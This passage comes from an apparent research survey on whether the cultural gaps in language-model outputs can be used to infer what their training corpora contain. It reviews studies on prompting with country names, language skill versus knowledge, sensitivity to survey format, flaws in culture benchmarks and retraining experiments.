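| **Plentiful in the corpus** | The model learned from the text. Or the prompt supplied the culture, or later training added it. | The question didn't bring it out, the answer had room for only a few places, or later training suppressed it. Or the text is plentiful but rarely names the culture. |
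| **Sparse in the corpus** | The model borrowed from a better-documented culture, guessed, searched the web or learned from later training. Or the auditor's count missed relevant text. | The model never learned about it. Or the question would have left it out anyway, or the auditor took too few samples. |

Inferring a corpus's contents from a model's output assumes that the model mentions what the corpus covers heavily and omits what it covers sparsely. Earlier sections contain many exceptions. PaLM 2 never recommended Stockholm or Dublin, though the web surely has a great deal of text about both. OLMo-7B named dishes borrowed from other cultures when a culture had few documents about food.

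An invented example shows how much these exceptions matter. Suppose an auditor studies 100 cultures, 50 with plenty of text in the corpus and 50 with little. The model leaves out 30 of the well-documented cultures and 45 of the others. A culture picked at random from the 75 missing ones has a 60 percent chance (45 in 75) of having little text, which is not much higher than the 50 percent chance for a culture picked from all 100.

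Now suppose the auditor asks about each culture by name, and the model fails on 5 of the well-documented cultures and 40 of the others. If the model fails on a culture, there is an 89 percent chance (40 of 45) that the culture has little text in the corpus. An absence is therefore much better evidence when the auditor has tried hard to get the missing material out of the model.

### Knowledge that the question didn't bring out

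In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered "green". The model had the information but didn't use it when the language was the only clue.

Researchers tested seven models on questions with two options, one American and one from another country, such as a pair of first names. They asked the questions in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali without naming a country, and in English after a statement such as "I live in Turkey". Naming the country usually raised the share of local answers by more than 10 percentage points. The average gain was 37 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 20 for the larger 70B version.

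Gemma 2 9B's results varied greatly by type of question:

| Questions | Local answers, no country named | Local answers, country named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | 43% | 100% |
| First names | 61% | 91% |
| Cultural questions written by a model | 56% | 79% |
| CulturalBench, written by people | 75% | 86% |

Random choice would score 50 percent. The perfect score on cities required very little knowledge of Turkey, because the model only had to choose a Turkish city over an American one for somebody who lives in Turkey. On CulturalBench, naming the country added only 11 points. The experiment is strong evidence that models fail to use basic knowledge they have, but weaker evidence that they do the same with detailed cultural knowledge.

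The comparison also changed the language, so some of the gain may come from models being better at English than at Bengali. Language can't explain all of the gain, since naming the United States in English questions also helped. Refusals can again be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. When the questions named no country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64 percent of those about cities and 32 percent of those about names.

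Even one word of context, such as the name of a local dish or currency, removed much of the gap. But naming the country made stories more alike, and another model used as a judge rated them more stereotyped. The increase in similarity was small, from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. Auditors need the country's name to find out what a model can produce, but the name itself may make the culture look more simplified.

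Veselovsky and colleagues also found traces of this knowledge inside Gemma. They measured how naming a country in a prompt changed the model's internal activity, then applied the same change when a prompt named no country. This raised the share of local answers from 43 to 80 percent for cities but only from 75 to 77 percent on CulturalBench, which again suggests that the hidden knowledge was mostly basic.

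Evidence from a model's internal activity can also mislead. Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, had Gemma 3 4B write 270 academic introductions as a British or a Chinese author. A simple classifier identified the nationality from the model's internal activity with 97 percent accuracy, yet the finished texts showed no significant differences in grammar or in markers such as hedging. Every prompt stated the author's nationality, so the classifier may have detected little more than traces of the instructions. The result therefore doesn't show that the model learned much from its training text about how Chinese academics write.

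### Weak language skills or missing knowledge?

Language creates a similar problem. A model might fail a question in Telugu because it lacks the fact or because it reads Telugu badly. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the two with about 80 models and 13 languages. They asked general and culture-specific questions in both English and the local language, then estimated each model's ability on a scale that allows for the difficulty of the questions:

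$$\text{knowledge gap} = (\text{local} - \text{English})_{\text{cultural}} - (\text{local} - \text{English})_{\text{general}}$$

On general questions, models always did better in English, by 0.79 on average. A drop of that size would take a model from 70 percent correct to about 51 percent. For Telugu and Nepali, the average differences were −1.22 on general questions and −0.27 on cultural ones, which gives a knowledge gap of −0.27 − (−1.22) = +0.95. The gap was positive in 98 percent of the model-language combinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often access local knowledge more easily through the local language, but that weak skills in that language hide this.

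The direction of translation could produce much of this result. The general questions came from a test translated from English, while the cultural ones came from local sources and the team translated them into English. If models do better on original wording than on translations, they have an advantage in English on the general questions and in the local language on the cultural ones. Because these advantages are in opposite directions, subtracting one language gap from the other adds them together. Native speakers checked the cultural translations, which reduces the problem, but general questions originally written in Telugu would be a better control.

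Even so, the study gives good reason not to treat a low score in Telugu as a measure of how much text describes Telugu speakers' lives. Languages with more resources had much smaller disadvantages on general questions (a correlation of 0.84), but the knowledge gap was not clearly linked to resources. The local-language advantage was also easier to see in the raw scores of leading models such as GPT-5.4, presumably because they read the languages better.

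### Answers that change with the form of the question

Some results reflect the questionnaire more than the model. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions about values. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor could therefore find that a model resembles Mexico more than Japan, but get a different result after reversing the options.

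In another test, the models compared job applicants' cover letters written to express opposite cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before their ratings significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions. The study also found that a country's position on one or two of these dimensions poorly predicted its overall cultural grouping, for both people and models. A model's answers about one part of life are therefore weak evidence of what its training text says about other parts.

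Khan and colleagues show that one design choice can create or remove an apparent bias. Earlier research had found that GPT-4o valued lives differently by nationality when it had to choose between two countries. GPT-4o chose a neutral option every time Khan and colleagues offered one, but preferences between countries returned when they removed it.

The neutral answers don't prove that the model has no such associations. They could be a polite default, like the positive statements about African Americans that masked a prejudice against their dialect in Hofmann and colleagues' tests. The forced choices don't reveal stable preferences either, and neither result is much evidence about the web text. Khan and colleagues still see some value in surveying models, and auditors can reduce the problem by averaging over many formats and choosing their analysis in advance.

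### A close match for the wrong reason

A model can match a country's survey results without having learned much about the country. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries were close together, near the middle of nearly every scale, so any country with moderate values will look well represented.

In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) gave three models descriptions of people by country, sex, age and education, and asked how important God was to each person from 1 to 10. They measured how far the models' answers would have to move along the scale to match real people's survey answers. This distance ranges from 0 (no movement) to 1 (the maximum). They used Slovakia in place of Poland, which wasn't in the survey.

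| People described | Qwen3 4B (built in China) | Gemma 3 12B (built in the United States) | Bielik 11B (built in Poland) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 0.436 | 0.199 | 0.173 |
| Slovak | 0.286 | 0.306 | 0.249 |
| American | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.288 |

Gemma seems to match Chinese people better than Americans. Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute this to the spread of the real answers. In China, 52 percent of people chose 1 and the average was 2.8, so a model that always answered 1 would score about (2.8 − 1) / 9 = 0.20, as good as Gemma's score, without capturing any of the differences among Chinese people. Americans are much more divided, with 39 percent choosing 10. Gemma mostly answered 7 for them, close to their average of 6.7, but still scored worse.

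The match with China isn't wholly an artefact, because Gemma must have given much lower answers for Chinese people than for Americans. The study describes Gemma as answering 7 for nearly everyone, but a constant 7 for China would give a distance of at least (7 − 2.8) / 9 = 0.47, more than twice the one in the table.

Qwen, the Chinese model, matched Chinese people worst because it usually gave them fairly high scores for religiosity. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that this was a default answer, possibly from later training. An auditor might instead infer from the scores that Qwen had learned from unusually religious text about China. The default answer seems more likely, though one survey question isn't enough to be sure.

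### Does better Danish bring Danish values?

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tried to separate the influence of pretraining on a model's values from that of later training. They asked six models, in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese, to imagine surveying ten random people, and compared the shares in favour of various positions with the World Values Survey. Danish and Dutch are each spoken mainly in one country, so if pretraining text shapes a model's values, its answers in Danish should resemble Danes' answers. If later training, which is mostly in English, matters more, the model's answers should lean towards American opinion.

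The results do not clearly fit either prediction. Five of the six models gave answers that leaned American in Dutch, three did so in Danish and none did in Portuguese. Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills matched local values better in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the models with better language skills matched local values less well. Each of these trends is based on only three models.

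How consistently a model answered predicted its match with the survey better than its language skills did. That is partly arithmetic, since random variation limits any correlation:

$$\text{highest expected correlation} = \sqrt{\text{correlation between repeated answers}}$$

If a model's repeated answers correlate at only 0.36, its expected correlation with a perfect survey can't exceed 0.6. The best match in Rystrøm and colleagues' study was about 0.4. Some of what looks like ignorance of Danish values may therefore be noise, which auditors can reduce by repeating each question more times. The study also used language as the only cultural clue, and Veselovsky and colleagues' results suggest this understates what models know.

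### What benchmarks count as culture

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, looked for six recurring flaws in well-known benchmarks. They describe a set of 20, but their table has 21 entries:

| Flaw | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Material from platforms dominated by Western, urban users | 20 |
| A few annotators stand in for a whole culture | 16 |
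| Survey scales replace moral reasoning | 7 |
| Countries stand in for cultures | 6 |
| The majority's answer counts as correct | 6 |
| Questions lack social or historical context | 4 |

These are the researchers' own judgements, and their text and table don't always match. In the text they criticise BBQ, a stereotype test, for lacking context, but in the table they don't. More broadly, they complain that most benchmarks treat culture as a set of facts or average opinions, whereas anthropologists study how people practise it and argue about it.

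The most common flaw in these benchmarks, drawing questions from Reddit, X and Wikipedia, also matters most for inferences about the corpus, because those sites are poor sources for finding out what the web leaves out. A model that scores well on such questions has learned the web's account of a culture, which may differ a great deal from the community's own. Treating the majority's answer as correct causes another error. If a corpus contains both sides of an argument about arranged marriage and the model gives the minority view, the benchmark counts the answer as wrong even though the model learned it from real text.

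AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend working with social scientists and communities from the start, and keeping disagreements in the data. This would make benchmarks slower to build and harder to score, but it would also give auditors material that a web crawl doesn't contain.

### Evidence that would support the inference

The easiest improvement is to repeat an audit on a model with a public corpus, as MEMOed did. The auditor can then count the text about a culture instead of guessing, and can tell which row of the table above applies. But if the corpus contains little text about Zambian clothing and the output mentions few Zambian garments, that still doesn't show that the first caused the second. The relationship between corpus and output may also differ in a closed model with different filters and later training.

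A dose-response pattern across many cultures would be better evidence. If models get their knowledge of cultures from text, that knowledge should increase with the amount of text about each culture, and the pattern should recur in different models. Culture-Gen's correlations fail this test because they were positive for some models and negative for others. If Chang and colleagues are right about a learnability threshold, the curve should also be nearly flat for the rarest items and rise once they appear often enough.

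Even a clear relationship between the amount of web text a country has and a model's outputs could be misleading, since countries with more web text also tend to be richer and probably appear more often in later training data. Comparing countries with similar wealth but different amounts of text would help. So would comparing common and rare dishes from the same country, which holds wealth and the number of people online constant.

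The strongest evidence comes from changing the training text while keeping everything else the same. Kandpal and colleagues did this for trivia by retraining a model without the relevant documents. In an early study of stereotypes, *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021) changed only the later training. They collected about 2,000 stereotypes from search engines' autocomplete suggestions for questions such as "Why are British people so". They tested several early language models to see how many of these stereotypes they reproduced, then trained models further on different news sources.

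The study found that the stereotypes and emotions that models attached to groups could shift quickly during further training. The models also differed considerably from one another before that training, though two of them, RoBERTa and BART, had learned from the same text. Both findings weaken inferences about a corpus from a model's output, because models pretrained on the same text can end up with different stereotypes.

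Czolgowski and Iyasele trained the language model Bielik for less than 15 minutes on 1,180 survey answers typical of the five American groups it had matched worst. None of the answers concerned religion, yet the model's answers about God moved closer to those of all five groups. After the training, the five groups it matched worst were all older Chinese people. If so little training can change which country a model misrepresents most, an auditor can't safely attribute the misrepresentation to that country's coverage in the pretraining corpus.

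In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) changed the pretraining text itself. They trained small models from scratch, each on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, with some models given articles from one continent and others a mix from Africa, America, Asia and Europe. The models trained on a single continent predicted new articles from that continent better than articles from elsewhere. Since the models had the same design and amount of text, the difference must come from the articles. This is good causal evidence that regional text shapes what a model predicts, but a model that predicts a Kenyan newspaper well may still describe Kenyan life poorly.

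The team also trained two versions of the mixed model on identical articles, one with each article's web address, country and continent at the top. They then asked both versions questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and named the country. At three billion parameters, the version trained with labels gave the appropriate answer for both countries in 24.1 percent of pairs, compared with 21.4 percent for the version trained without them. The difference is small, and both versions usually failed. But an auditor who saw only the answers might conclude that the better version was trained on more local news, when both were trained on the same articles.

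Mukherjee and colleagues trained eight further models, each without text from one continent. Asking models like these Culture-Gen's questions about a neighbour would show what a model writes about Ghanaians after training on no African newspapers. Researchers could then put back 1 percent, 10 percent and finally all of the African articles, replacing other text each time to keep the total the same. They would also need to give every version the same later training, since Sahu and colleagues found much less cultural content in instruction data than in web pages. If Ghanaian dishes appeared in the base model's answers as the articles returned but disappeared after that training, their absence from a finished chatbot would be weak evidence that the web text lacked them.
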